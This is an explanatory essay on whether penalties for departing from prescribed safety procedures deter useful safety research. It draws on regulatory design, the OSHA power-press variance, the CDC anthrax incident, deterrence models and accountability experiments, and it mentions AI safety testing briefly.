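# How penalties for departing from prescribed safety procedures affect safety research

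## What kind of rule is at issue, and what counts as departing from it?

Many safety rules prescribe a procedure and penalise anyone who departs from it. Regulators use them in laboratories, factories, hospitals and aircraft, partly because an inspector can check a procedure more easily than a result. Such a rule can also hinder a specialist who wants to test whether another procedure would be safer. Critics hold that the penalties suppress the experiments that lead to better practice. Defenders answer that specialists who improvise with dangerous materials hurt people. Judging between them requires being clear about which rules and conduct each side has in mind.

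A hypothetical laboratory must sterilise contaminated equipment in steam at 121 °C for at least half an hour. One of its researchers suspects that a chemical vapour would kill more of the organisms inside narrow tubing, where steam penetrates badly. The laboratory's rule resembles a real one. California's law on medical waste, in FindLaw's copy, requires operators to check in every cycle that the steriliser has reached 121 °C for at least half an hour. According to the California Department of Public Health's *Alternative Technologies for Medical Waste Treatment*, steam at that setting and incineration need no special approval, but alternative technologies do. Steam is therefore the approved procedure, meaning the way of working that a regulator, or a body acting under its rules, has accepted for a given activity.

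A prescriptive rule states which steps people must take, whatever the result. Under such a rule, the researcher is in breach as soon as she switches to vapour, even if every spore dies. The legislature could instead have written a performance-based rule, which sets a result to achieve, such as no living spores on the equipment afterwards, and leaves the method open. The vapour would then be lawful if it worked. Or the legislature could have written a management-based rule, which requires an organisation to write its own safety plan and keep to it. The laboratory would then study its hazards, choose steam or vapour, and answer to an inspector for the quality of the plan and for following it.

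Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), the usual source for the management-based category, sorts rules by the stage of an organisation's work at which they intervene. Prescriptive rules (which it calls technology-based) intervene when people act, performance-based rules when results come out, and management-based rules when managers plan. One of its examples is HACCP, a food-safety system under which a meat processor identifies each point in production where it can remove or reduce a hazard, sets its own limit for that point and records whether it stayed within the limit. American meat processors need no advance approval for these plans, although inspectors can later find a plan inadequate. Coglianese and Lazer count the freedom to experiment among the advantages of this design. That seems right for the firm, but a worker on the processing line still faces a fixed list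 of steps, now written by the employer.

The designs also differ in the kind of accountability they create. Under a prescriptive rule, people answer for how they worked (process accountability). Under a performance-based rule, they answer for their results (outcome accountability). Under a management-based rule, the organisation answers for a process it designed itself.

The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* points out that regulators often combine these designs and that people use the labels inconsistently. California's steam clause, for example, sets a temperature and a time, names a result (sterilisation of the entire load) and requires written operating procedures for each steriliser. The dispute over penalties concerns the part of a rule that prescribes the steps.

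### Five ways of not following the procedure

Suppose an inspector finds equipment that never got its half hour of steam. At least five different things may have happened.

The British workplace regulator, HSE, separates errors, which are unintended, from violations, which are deliberate deviations from a rule or procedure. Here, a departure is a knowing choice to work differently from the approved procedure, with or without permission. A technician who misreads a timer has made a slip, which does not count as a departure.

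The staff may instead cut every cycle to twenty minutes because the queue is long and nothing has gone wrong so far. This is a routine shortcut. NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, describes a routine violation as one that most members of a workplace commit, and says that violations tend to be well-intentioned. But nobody here compares the twenty-minute loads with thirty-minute ones, so the staff would not notice a small rise in surviving spores and don't learn whether the shorter cycle is safe.

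In an emergency departure, someone leaves the procedure because following it would make an immediate danger worse. For example, an operator might shut down the steriliser when its door seal fails mid-cycle.

The researcher with the vapour runs a planned experiment. She contaminates two sets of tubing in the same way, treats one with steam and the other with vapour, and counts what survives. She has permission only if someone with the authority to approve the experiment has done so. Only planned experiments, with or without permission, are safety research, meaning inquiry intended to find out whether a safety practice works or whether another works better. A shortcut or an improvisation in an emergency may suggest a good hypothesis, but somebody still has to test it.

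Unauthorised experiments fit poorly into official lists of violations. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum, in *Managing human reliability*, recognises four types: routine violations; situational violations, where strict compliance would leave the job undone; exceptional violations, which occur under unusual circumstances; and reckless violations, committed despite known dangers to oneself and others. An investigator using that list would probably have to classify the vapour experiment as "exceptional" or "reckless", and either label would reveal little about whether it was a good experiment.

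A departure is also not safety research merely because a scientist makes it. On 5 June 2014 a scientist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta prepared extracts from eight dangerous bacteria, including the anthrax bacillus, for analysis by mass spectrometry (*CDC Report on the Potential Exposure to Anthrax*, 2014). Eight days later a laboratory scientist saw unexpected growth on an anthrax sterility plate. The specimens on that plate had been treated for only ten minutes, whereas the material sent to laboratories with lower containment had been treated for 24 hours, but the growth meant that the material sent out might have been alive too. CDC attributed the incident mainly to the lack of an approved, written study plan reviewed by senior staff, and listed unapproved sterilisation techniques among the contributing factors. The laboratory was sterilising the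 extracts for mass spectrometry, not studying sterilisation, so a penalty that frightened it into seeking review first would not have prevented any safety research.

### Rules about the hazard and rules about the experiment

Either of two kinds of rules can block the researcher's experiment. One kind governs the hazardous practice itself, such as the requirement to sterilise in steam. The other governs research on that practice, including who reviews the study plan, who must consent, and what the experimenter has to show beforehand. A review board could still refuse the study if the steam rule were repealed, and the board's approval would not permit what the steam rule forbids unless that rule contains an exemption.

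The layers of rules also accumulate. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Regulatory Environment for Science* (1986), written for the US Congress, found controls on the choice of research topic, on procedures and on the publication of results. It warned that so many controls, imposed one at a time without coordination, might together harm the progress of science.

American workplace law has both layers, and one company dealt with them for almost forty years. A mechanical power press stamps metal parts with a descending ram that can amputate a hand. The federal workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), adopted a standard for these presses in 1971. The standard allowed a light curtain, a sensor that detects a hand in the danger zone, to serve as a guard, but prohibited using it to start the stroke once the zone was clear. Operators had to start each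 stroke with two palm buttons or a foot control, which tired them and did not protect anyone else nearby. Interlake Stamping, an Ohio manufacturer, applied to OSHA in 1974 to use the light curtain for both purposes, as was already done in Europe.

The company needed a variance, which is OSHA's permission to depart from a standard under stated conditions. Variances make sense mainly for prescriptive rules. OSHA often denies requests to vary a performance standard, because such a standard already lets employers choose their method. An employer who wants to test a new safety method must get an experimental variance before any testing starts, and getting a variance typically takes about a year. The applicant must also describe the experimental design in detail, collect a signed statement from each worker who volunteers, and show that the experiment will protect workers at least as well as the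 standard does.

That last demand is awkward because the experiment is often meant to find out whether the new method protects workers just as well. Interlake could point to Swedish and German data that showed almost no accidents, but a method that had never been used would have no such record.

OSHA granted Interlake the experimental variance in August 1976, for one year and five presses (OSHA, 1977). It extended the variance until 1982, and an interim order then let the company continue until 2013. OSHA's *Revocation of an Experimental Variance and Interim Order* (2014) records Interlake's statement that no worker was injured while using the system in 36 years. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it is self-reported, it covers a handful of presses (two by 2012), and the notice includes no injury rate for similar presses under the ordinary rule.

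OSHA used the extensions partly to gather information for a new standard, and in 1988 it amended the old one to allow the practice everywhere, provided that an OSHA-approved third party validated each system at installation and every year afterwards. No third party ever completed an application for approval. OSHA's review (2004) found that Interlake was still the only company that could legally use such a system on a mechanical power press, although the agency had expected the systems to raise productivity by an average of 24.3 per cent per press and to make the work safer. Interlake gave up in September 2013 because it judged the terms OSHA had offered for a permanent variance too costly.

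OSHA's account mentions no penalties. The ban on the practice held other factories back until 1988, and a lack of validators held them back afterward. This complicates any estimate of the effect of penalties, because an outside observer can't tell whether an experiment didn't happen because of fear of a fine or the burden of getting permission.

Interlake's variance also worked as a safe harbour, which is a promise, in law or contract, not to punish conduct that meets stated conditions. It covered one employer at one site, whereas other safe harbours cover anyone who meets the conditions. Section 6452 of the California Labor Code lets state regulators, like OSHA, grant a temporary variance for an approved experiment to validate new safety techniques. The researcher with the vapour might need one permission covering her colleagues' safety and another covering the waste.

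### The penalties and the claim about them

A researcher who goes ahead without permission risks different penalties in different fields. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges and regulators can impose fines; the federal workplace safety statute in the U.S. Code (2010) includes both civil and criminal penalties. A funder can withdraw its money. A licensing body can revoke the licence that a doctor, a pilot or a whole facility needs to operate. Anyone the experiment harms can sue, and may use the departure from approved procedure as evidence of negligence. American workplace fines fall on the employer, whereas losing a professional licence can end an individual's career. How much either penalty deters a researcher depends on what she expects to gain by going ahead.

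The claim that such penalties hold back safety research rests on four premises:

1. Safety practice improves partly through departures.
2. Penalties deter departures.
3. Penalties deter useful departures along with reckless ones.
4. Rule-makers without expertise cannot tell useful departures from reckless ones.

The third premise describes a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful or useful conduct because they fear a penalty. The fourth concerns the non-specialist regulator, a rule-maker that lacks working expertise in the activity it regulates.

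Any of the four premises could be false while the others hold, so the following sections test each one. For instance, departures might contribute to progress almost entirely through authorised trials, in which case punishing unauthorised ones would do little to slow it. Or researchers might know so little about the penalties that the threat hardly affects them. The power press case already casts some doubt on the premise about expertise, because people who knew presses well helped create both obstacles. OSHA took its 1971 ban from the industry's own consensus standard, and industry and unions together recommended the third-party validation that left the 1988 permission unused.

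Even if all four premises are true, the penalties may still do more good than harm. That depends on how many reckless departures they prevent for each useful one they suppress, and on how bad the reckless ones would have been.

The question now arises in artificial intelligence because governments have begun to write safety duties for AI developers. Developers and outside testers have had only a few years to work out how to test large models for dangerous abilities, and they revise their methods as the models change. Procedures fixed in law become outdated even in slow-moving trades. OSHA found that by 2004 computers often controlled power presses and had introduced hazards that its standard, first adopted in 1971, did not address. Methods for testing AI models change much faster. If the four premises hold, punishing departures could do more harm in AI than it has in older fields.

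## Why would a penalty stop a useful departure?

A researcher who departs from the approved procedure bears any penalty herself, but most of the benefit of a safer method goes to other people. The penalty can therefore deter her from running an experiment that nearly everyone would want her to run. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this happens and when the deterrent effect is welcome.

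Suppose the researcher with the vapour has a 0.3 chance of finding a safer method. The method would be worth 200 in total, 20 of it to her, perhaps as reputation or saved time. She gives up 2 to run the test, and we assume for now that it can't hurt anybody.

| Situation | Her expected gain | What she does | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.3 × 20 − 2 = 4 | Runs the test | 0.3 × 200 − 2 = 58 |
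| 0.2 chance of a penalty of 50 | 4 − 0.2 × 50 = −6 | Drops the test | 0 |
| Same penalty, but permission costs 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 | Gets permission and runs the test | 58 − 3 = 55 |

With the penalty in place, society forgoes an expected benefit of 58. A regulator looking at the laboratory's record would find no breaches or fines and might conclude that the rule was working well.

The break-even penalty is 20, because a 0.2 chance of losing 20 cancels her gain of 4. If she received more than 40 of the 200 in benefit, she would run the test despite a penalty of 50.

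If she can ask for permission, she will run the test as long as the burden of getting it is less than 4. The penalty is useful here because without it she would have no reason to seek a review. But if the burden were 5, she would neither apply nor run the test. An OSHA variance typically takes a year, which suggests that the burden of getting permission can be high in practice.

Now add a 0.05 chance that the test harms other people, and call the size of that harm H. Society's expected gain falls to 58 − 0.05H, which is positive only if H is below 1,160. If H is higher, society is better off when a penalty stops her. At a harm of 5,000, society would lose 192 on average from the test, so preventing one such test outweighs the loss of three harmless ones. A flat penalty of 50 stops both the risky tests and the harmless ones. Whether it does good overall depends on how many there are of each,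 and a non-specialist regulator may have little idea of either the 0.3 or the 0.05. The researcher may misjudge them too, and she has reasons to be hopeful about her own idea.

If the flat penalty were replaced with a penalty equal to the harm she causes, she could run the harmless test. But she would still abandon the test once H exceeded 80, because she would bear all of the harm and receive a tenth of the benefit. Every test with a harm between 80 and 1,160 would benefit society overall but leave her worse off.

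### When nobody knows where the line is

The researcher in the example knows that using the vapour breaks the rule, but legal limits are often vague. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), Calfee and Craswell analysed how this uncertainty affects people who simply weigh losses against gains. They found that it can make people too cautious (over-compliance) or not cautious enough (under-compliance).

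One of their examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. Running more trains, or spending less on spark arresters, raises the risk, x. The railway gains B(x) and its neighbours suffer an expected loss of L(x). A court settles the highest permissible risk only after the railway has chosen, and F(x) is the probability that this limit turns out to be lower than x. A railway in breach pays the whole loss, so its expected gain is B(x) − F(x)L(x). At the level of risk that is best for society, x\*, a small increase in risk changes the railway's expected gain at the rate

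[1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) L(x\*)

where the prime marks a rate of change. If this is positive, the railway takes too much risk; if it is negative, the railway takes too little. The first term reflects the chance of escaping liability, which lets the railway ignore part of the damage. The second reflects the fact that a more careful railway is also less likely to have to pay anything at all, so extra caution saves it more than the damage that the caution prevents.

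The steriliser example shows both forces, again with invented numbers. Suppose the half-hour rule is replaced with a duty to steam each load "for an adequate time". Inspectors might insist on any minimum between 20 and 40 minutes, all equally likely, and they fine the laboratory 50 for a load that falls short. Each minute of steam costs the laboratory 1. If inspectors check every load, each extra minute in that range cuts the chance of a fine by 0.05 and so saves 2.5 in expected fines. The laboratory will steam for 40 minutes even if 30 would do. If inspectors check only one load in ten, an extra minute saves 0.25, and the fine gives the laboratory no financial reason to steam at all.

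People tend to over-comply when a little extra caution greatly improves their chance of escaping the penalty, and when even a slight breach brings a heavy one. They tend to under-comply when they will probably escape anyway. Calfee and Craswell show that over-compliance would disappear if courts charged the railway only for the harm beyond what a lawful level of risk would have caused, because a slight breach would then bring almost no penalty. They also show that over-compliance is quite likely even when courts are not biased towards strictness and the possible limits lie symmetrically around the right one. It is more likely still among people who dislike risk.

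Losing a professional licence is a heavy penalty, and it can be the same for a small breach as for a large one. The theory therefore predicts that staff who could lose their licences will be too cautious in a closely watched laboratory and careless in one that inspectors rarely visit. It does not support the idea that penalties discourage research everywhere.

The model also leaves out the benefits that research brings to other people. In the model, the railway receives the whole benefit of running trains, and everyone else only suffers from the sparks. In that setting, a traditional formula for fines, which divides the harm by the chance of punishment, works well for someone with just two options, such as running a test or dropping it. In the worked example, where the harm is 200, the formula divides the expected harm of 10 by 0.2 to give a fine of 50. That is the penalty in the table, and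 it would stop a test whose expected value to society, after subtracting the harm, is 48. A regulator could measure the harm perfectly and still deter too much, because the formula doesn't include the benefits to other people.

Uncertainty can also drive people out of an activity. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that greater uncertainty may change a firm's compliance effort only slightly, up or down, but clearly leaves the firm worse off because it raises the risk that a regulator will disapprove. They use this to explain why large companies accept less favourable rules as long as they are clear. A company with a product to sell will usually put up with the added risk, but a researcher can avoid it by choosing another topic.

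### Would flexible language help?

If fixed steps get in the way of experiments, an obvious remedy is to replace them with a general duty. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, draws the distinction on which this proposal depends. A rule, in his sense, has its content before anyone acts, like the requirement of 121 °C for half an hour. A standard gets its content only afterwards, when a court or an inspector decides what "adequate" meant in the case at hand. (OSHA's "standard" for power presses was mostly a rule in this sense.)

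A rule can be too broad or too narrow. The steam rule forbids the vapour experiment even if it is safe, and permits steam in narrow tubing, where steam works badly. Someone applying a standard could judge both cases correctly in hindsight, but the researcher has to guess the verdict in advance, and guessing can lead to decisions like the laboratory's choice to steam for 40 minutes.

In *Risk-based regulation is vague regulation*, the blogger learninghealthadam complains that organisations in US medical research respond to "risk-based" regulation by controlling everything tightly. Such regulation asks an organisation to sort its activities by risk and control the riskier ones more tightly, which should leave low-risk work fairly free.

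For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require experimental drugs for phase I trials, the first small tests in people, to meet the full manufacturing rules for commercial production. It asks makers to consider carefully the hazards of the manufacturing environment. Universities often apply the full rules anyway, and the belief that the FDA requires them is so common that a venture capital firm, 8VC, published a paper urging the agency to change. 8VC estimated that following the full rules often costs more than $10 million and can cause a delay of as much as a year.

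The blogger sees the same pattern in how companies check trial data. Until 2013 the FDA expected them to compare every item recorded at a trial site with the copy in their own systems. It then began encouraging them to concentrate on high-risk data, but few have done so. University ethics boards likewise still review low-risk studies that the regulations exempt, even after a 2018 change widened the exemptions. The latest international guidelines for clinical trials, ICH E6(R3), add the words "proportionate" and "risk-based" throughout, but the blogger thinks there is almost no chance that this will change researchers' behaviour.

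These examples come from an opinion writer, who gives no figures for how many institutions behave this way. They are good evidence that institutions do more than the regulator asks, but weaker evidence that vagueness is the reason. Habit might explain the data checks, and the writer concedes that a team hoping to sell its drug has good reason to follow the full manufacturing rules from the start, because switching to them later is harder. Still, Calfee and Craswell's theory predicts this pattern when institutions face a large penalty and an unclear line. The pattern suggests that softer wording may do little for experimenters while the penalties stay the same.

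Kaplow's analysis points to a better option because it separates when a law gets its content from how detailed the law is. A rule can therefore allow experiments without becoming vague. The steam rule could let any laboratory try another method on a fixed number of deliberately contaminated test pieces, as long as it steams every piece before anything leaves the room. The researcher would know in advance that she would not be punished, and steaming the pieces afterwards would keep H small. The blogger proposes similar remedies, namely more safe harbours and clearer lines.

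### Early failure and unfamiliar methods

Even with a clear exemption, researchers may avoid new methods if they are held responsible for failed results. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) explains why with a model of a worker who chooses a method in each of two periods. A conventional method has a known chance of success. A new method has an unknown chance that seems lower at first, but a single success would make it look better than the conventional one. The worker can try the new method in the first period, then keep it if it succeeds or go back if it fails, so part of the value of the first attempt is the information it provides.

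A made-up example helps show how punishment interferes. Suppose the conventional method has a 0.5 chance of success in each period, while the new method's chance starts at 0.45 and rises to 0.7 after one success. Two periods of conventional work produce 1 success on average. Trying the new method first, and keeping it only if it succeeds, produces 0.45 + (0.45 × 0.7) + (0.55 × 0.5) = 1.04, so it is the better plan.

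A fine for failing in the first period sends the worker back to the conventional method if it is worth more than 0.8 of a success, because the new method is slightly more likely to fail in that period. The same fine applied to failures in both periods would not do this, because the new method leads to fewer failures in total.

In Manso's model, the contract that best encourages exploration therefore tolerates or even rewards early failure, and pays for later success. A worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. Ederer and Manso later found support for such contracts in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental*.

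The threat of dismissal has a less predictable effect. It helps by discouraging laziness, but it also makes the conventional method more attractive, and either effect can be stronger. If the employer can promise pay for only one period at a time, it may be unable to motivate exploration at all. For regulators, this suggests that an informal assurance that honest failures won't be punished does little to encourage exploration if the next official can withdraw it.

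Manso's model is an imperfect analogy for safety rules, because a failure in the model reduces the employer's output and hurts no one outside the firm. Tolerating a failed test, in which a vapour leaves spores alive on a test piece, is quite different from tolerating a colleague's infection. But prescriptive rules are in one respect harsher than the pay schemes Manso criticises, because they penalise the researcher for leaving the procedure even when the new method works.

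Courts can penalise novelty even where no written procedure exists. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue in *Torts and Innovation* that American courts do this whenever they judge care by custom, meaning what others in the same trade normally do. In the paper's example, a physician named Jane invents a new way to stabilise the heads of people with back injuries from car accidents. The customary treatment permanently injures 5 per cent of patients and hers injures 2 per cent, at the same cost. Among a thousand patients, her method would prevent thirty permanent injuries. But a physician who follows custom may defeat every lawsuit over the fifty injuries the customary treatment causes, while Jane may have to pay for all twenty that hers causes.

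Rules of evidence make her position worse. Many state courts exclude expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus, and a new method may not have that consensus behind it yet. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, this problem is probably more important than "defensive medicine", ordering unnecessary treatment to avoid lawsuits. Unnecessary treatment ordinarily raises costs, whereas the loss of an innovation directly affects patients' health.

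Parchomovsky and Stein expect substantial improvements to reach patients despite liability, and they grant that custom makes verdicts more predictable. They also predict that inventors will stick to small improvements on familiar technology. These two predictions are hard to reconcile unless familiar technology can also produce substantial improvements. One of their remedies is for courts to drop custom and compare costs and benefits directly. The other is to give innovations the legal status that custom enjoys.

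Jane's case is persuasive partly because the reader knows both injury rates. Nobody could know them until many patients had been treated, and until then a court has difficulty telling Jane from a reckless colleague. The essay assumes that inventors expect no liability during early research and face it when they bring the invention into use. Judging by custom therefore discourages research mostly by reducing what a discovery is worth. In the worked example, if fear of lawsuits kept other laboratories from adopting the vapour and the researcher's reward fell from 20 to 6, she would not run the test even if the test itself carried no penalty.

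The influence of custom varies by state. Peters (2024) cites a 2018 decision in which the Nebraska Supreme Court still defined the standard of care by customary practice, but many other states now let juries decide what a reasonable physician would have done. Where custom governs, it can become stricter over time. Gibson (2008), in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, describes physicians who order extra tests because they are unsure how much care the law requires. As others copy them, the extra tests become normal practice, and courts begin to treat them as the minimum. A physician who wants to find out whether patients would do as well without the tests then has to depart from custom.

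### Departures that nobody reports

Instead of running the test openly or giving it up, the researcher could run it in secret. Suppose secrecy cuts her chance of punishment from 0.2 to 0.02. She can't publish, but she can use a successful method in her own laboratory, which is worth 15 to her and nothing to anyone else. Her expected gain is 0.3 × 15 − 2 − 0.02 × 50 = 1.5, so she goes ahead.

Before counting any harm, society's expected gain from the secret test is 2.5, compared with 58 from the open test. The people nearby still face the 0.05 chance of harm, so the secret test is worth running only if H is below 50, while the open test is worth running if H is below 1,160. When H is between those two figures, an open test is better for society than no test, and no test is better than a secret one. In that range, a penalty that turns open tests into secret ones is worse than one that stops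 them.

A penalty above 125 would stop this secret test as well. But anyone who still went ahead would have an even stronger reason to keep quiet, even about failures, so other laboratories could unknowingly repeat a dangerous mistake. The problem is worst where inspectors learn about departures mainly from researchers' own papers and incident reports. There, the penalty discourages reporting more than it discourages departures.

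There is little evidence that penalties lead people to hide safety experiments. A post by learninghealthadam draws an analogy to conservation law: landowners have killed endangered animals to keep the authorities from declaring their land a protected habitat, a practice known as "shoot, shovel, and shut up". The post also describes scientists who keep quiet about their objections to compliance rules for fear that administrators will slow their research, and it reports that the FDA struggles to get frank feedback from drug companies. It suggests that organisations discourage dissent because open disagreement with a safety practice looks like proof of a poor safety culture. None of these examples is a documented case of someone hiding an experiment.

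Such cases would be hard to document. The number of published experiments could fall because researchers have dropped their tests or because they have stopped talking about them, and the two problems need different remedies. Making permission easier to get would bring back the dropped tests. Researchers who hide their tests would also need protection when they report what they did, as aviation has tried to provide for pilots. Anonymous surveys could help distinguish the two problems. The blogger recommends that the FDA use surveys and anonymous tip boxes to learn how companies apply its rules in practice.

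## What do experiments show about people who must answer for following procedure?

Calfee and Craswell's railway and Manso's worker both calculate what they stand to lose from a choice. Real people also care about how they look to the people judging them, and psychologists have studied this pressure in the laboratory for more than forty years. Many of their experiments compare process accountability with outcome accountability. Having to explain oneself is milder than a fine or a lost licence, but the experiments can show whether people who must answer for a procedure follow it more closely and make better decisions as a result.

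In most direct comparisons, people who had to explain how they reached a decision (process accountability) have done better than people who had to answer for its results (outcome accountability). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review experiments in which the first group searched for information more thoroughly, paid closer attention and gave probabilities that matched events better. In one of these experiments, Simonson and Staw (1992) found that the first group also put less money into a failing project.

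Psychologists have proposed several reasons. Someone who expects to explain herself may consider more of the evidence. She may also stay calmer because she knows that a defensible procedure will protect her if she is unlucky. This second explanation has little support so far. In *Hour of Judgment*, a doctoral thesis on accountability, Sluga (2021) knew of only one experiment that had measured stress, and its participants were about equally stressed under both kinds of accountability. Sluga also notes that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could not reproduce the finding about failing projects.

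### When people know what the evaluator wants

In most of these experiments, the participants did not know which procedures their evaluators would consider good. People who don't know this have to prepare for any objection, so they think the problem through. In a workplace with a fixed procedure, people know what their evaluators want, and following the procedure is the easiest defence. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock therefore warn that heavy-handed process accountability at work can lead people to conform to defective practices.

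In an early experiment that Sluga describes, Tetlock asked people to take a position on controversial social issues and told them to expect to justify it. Those who knew their audience's views shifted towards those views, while those who did not know them reasoned in a more complex way in their private notes. Tetlock said in an interview with Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. In his account, accountability helps when people respect their audience, do not know its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. A researcher who answers to an inspector for following the steam rule does not meet the second condition, because the researcher knows what the inspector wants to hear.

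A researcher who must answer to colleagues may conform to their preferences instead of to the prescribed procedure. According to *Do the Right Thing*, which reports experiments on accountability among managers, people who must justify a decision can come to favour their group's preferred way of deciding. In an advertising agency, for example, the research department tends to prefer quantitative analysis, and the creative department personal judgement.

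How evaluators treat people may also matter. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock point out in their review that most participants under process accountability expected an interview about their reasoning, which may have made them feel respected, while some participants under outcome accountability only received a cash bonus for good results. They offer this as a plausible explanation and do not test it, but they cite other research in which people react badly to controls that depict them as lazy or incompetent. If respect produced part of the improvement, a safety rule that treats specialists as careless would not produce that part.

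The benefit of process accountability also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments on predicting a quantity from several clues. In the version that Sluga later repeated, participants played a marketing manager predicting the popularity of phones for elderly people from their colour, size, shape and keyboard layout. The experimenters told some participants that they would be judged only on how well they justified their predictions, and others that they would be judged only on accuracy. Those who had to justify their predictions did better when each feature added a fixed amount to a phone's popularity, but not in a more complex task, where remembering similar cases helps more than weighing the features one by one.

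When Sluga repeated the simple version, mostly with business students, the advantage was about half as large as in the original and the statistical evidence was much weaker. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen found no effect in their own experiments (*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, 2017). Many studies support the claim that process accountability improves judgement, but Sluga knew of almost no other independent replications.

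### Sticking too closely and straying too far

Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, come closer to the situation of someone working under a prescriptive rule. They studied excessive conformity, which is following a rule when one should depart from it, and the opposite error, excessive deviation. Their participants learned to predict an outcome from several clues that were only partly reliable, a task known as multiple-cue probability learning.

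In an invented example, a technician has to predict whether each load from the steriliser will be free of spores, and a prescribed rule gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. If the rule's errors are random, she should always follow it. If she instead departs from it at random in a fifth of cases, hoping to catch the exceptions, she will be right only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

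Now suppose that a fifth of the loads contain narrow tubing, and that the rule is right for only 30 per cent of those. The rule is still right 80 per cent of the time overall, but always following it is now a mistake, because she could raise her accuracy to 88 per cent by predicting the opposite whenever she sees narrow tubing.

Patil, Tetlock and Mellers found that process accountability encouraged people to conform too much, while outcome accountability encouraged them to deviate too much. Which error does more harm depends on how good the prescribed rule is and how much the outcome depends on chance. According to Sluga's summary of the research, outcome accountability leads to better performance when the prescribed standard is wrong for the task. A safety experiment would also be most valuable then, because there is a better procedure to find.

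People who must answer for results do not necessarily find better strategies. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock describe an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) in which people who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to use a rule that the experimenters had explicitly given them. Patil and colleagues take this as a sign that outcome accountability can motivate people to look for better strategies, but the participants could equally have been responding to exceptions that were due to chance.

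In two further studies by Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, self-focused group norms reduced the excessive conformity that process accountability produced, and other-focused norms reduced the excessive deviation that outcome accountability produced.

*Systemic incongruity* (Patil, 2014), an earlier doctoral thesis, reports a similar pattern for cultural values. In two laboratory experiments, people avoided both errors better when an individualist culture was paired with process accountability, or a collectivist culture with outcome accountability. Patil argues that the mismatch makes people switch between the details and the larger picture. In a field study, working supervisors in a collectivist culture with process accountability preferred employees who conformed, while those in an individualist culture with outcome accountability preferred employees who deviated. Supervisors in mismatched settings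 had no clear preference.

A close-knit laboratory with a strict procedure might therefore discourage departures far more than the official penalty alone would, because a researcher's supervisor would think less of her for trying one. The same penalty might have much less effect in a laboratory that values independence, so it is risky to generalise from any single workplace.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

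Most of these experiments lasted a single session, which gives people little time to discover that a rule works badly. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues followed 1,850 forecasters from August 2014 to June 2015 in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017). The forecasters gave probabilities for up to 137 political and economic questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June, and could revise each forecast until its question closed. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams.

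All of them first took a 90-minute course in good forecasting practice. It taught them, for example, to check how often similar events had happened before and to review their past mistakes. The experimenters then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- Under outcome accountability, only accuracy counted, and forecasters could use or ignore the guidelines.
- Under process accountability, only the quality of the forecasting process counted. Half of the score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of the written reasoning.
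- Under hybrid accountability, accuracy and process counted equally.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives 75 per cent to the correct one of two options scores 0.125. The table shows the score for the average forecast in each condition, and how often a written justification persuaded a reader from outside these groups to change her own forecast.

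| Accountability | Brier score (lower is better) | Readings that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The difference in accuracy between outcome and process accountability is statistically clear but modest. On a question with two options, it is like assigning the correct one a probability of 63 per cent instead of 59 per cent. Forecasters with no accountability did worse, scoring 0.411, but they are a poor comparison group because the experimenters did not randomly assign them alongside the others and gave them no training or feedback.

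Individual forecasters who answered for their procedure were about as accurate on early questions as those who answered for their results, but the results group was more accurate on later ones. The results group's average forecast also improved relative to the procedure group's while each question was open. Chang and colleagues conclude that people who answer for results adapt better to a changing world because they can try out strategies and keep the ones that work. That would fit the claim that answering for procedure discourages useful experiments.

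There are two reasons for caution. First, the experimenters never changed the task conditions partway through to see who would notice, so the evidence for adaptation is the growing gap. Second, the groups received different feedback. Outcome forecasters saw an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Process forecasters learned what had happened, but saw their detailed accuracy scores only after the season. Part of the gap may come from seeing scores during the season.

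In every condition, forecasters who reported using the guidelines more often were more accurate, so the guidelines themselves were not at fault. Yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate. The process forecasters can't have simply inflated the habits that counted towards their score, because the experimenters did not tell them exactly which habits those were. They may have put their effort into explaining their forecasts well, since readers' ratings made up half of the score.

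People held accountable for their process wrote more persuasive justifications. When readers changed their forecasts, the change improved accuracy 85 per cent of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group the writer came from. Process accountability therefore helped knowledge spread, but it did not make each piece of advice any better.

The hybrid group forecast more accurately than the process group and was almost as persuasive, which matters because spreading knowledge is very important in safety research. This suggests that a rule could let researchers depart from the procedure if they explain their method and report their results. OSHA's experimental variances already work partly this way.

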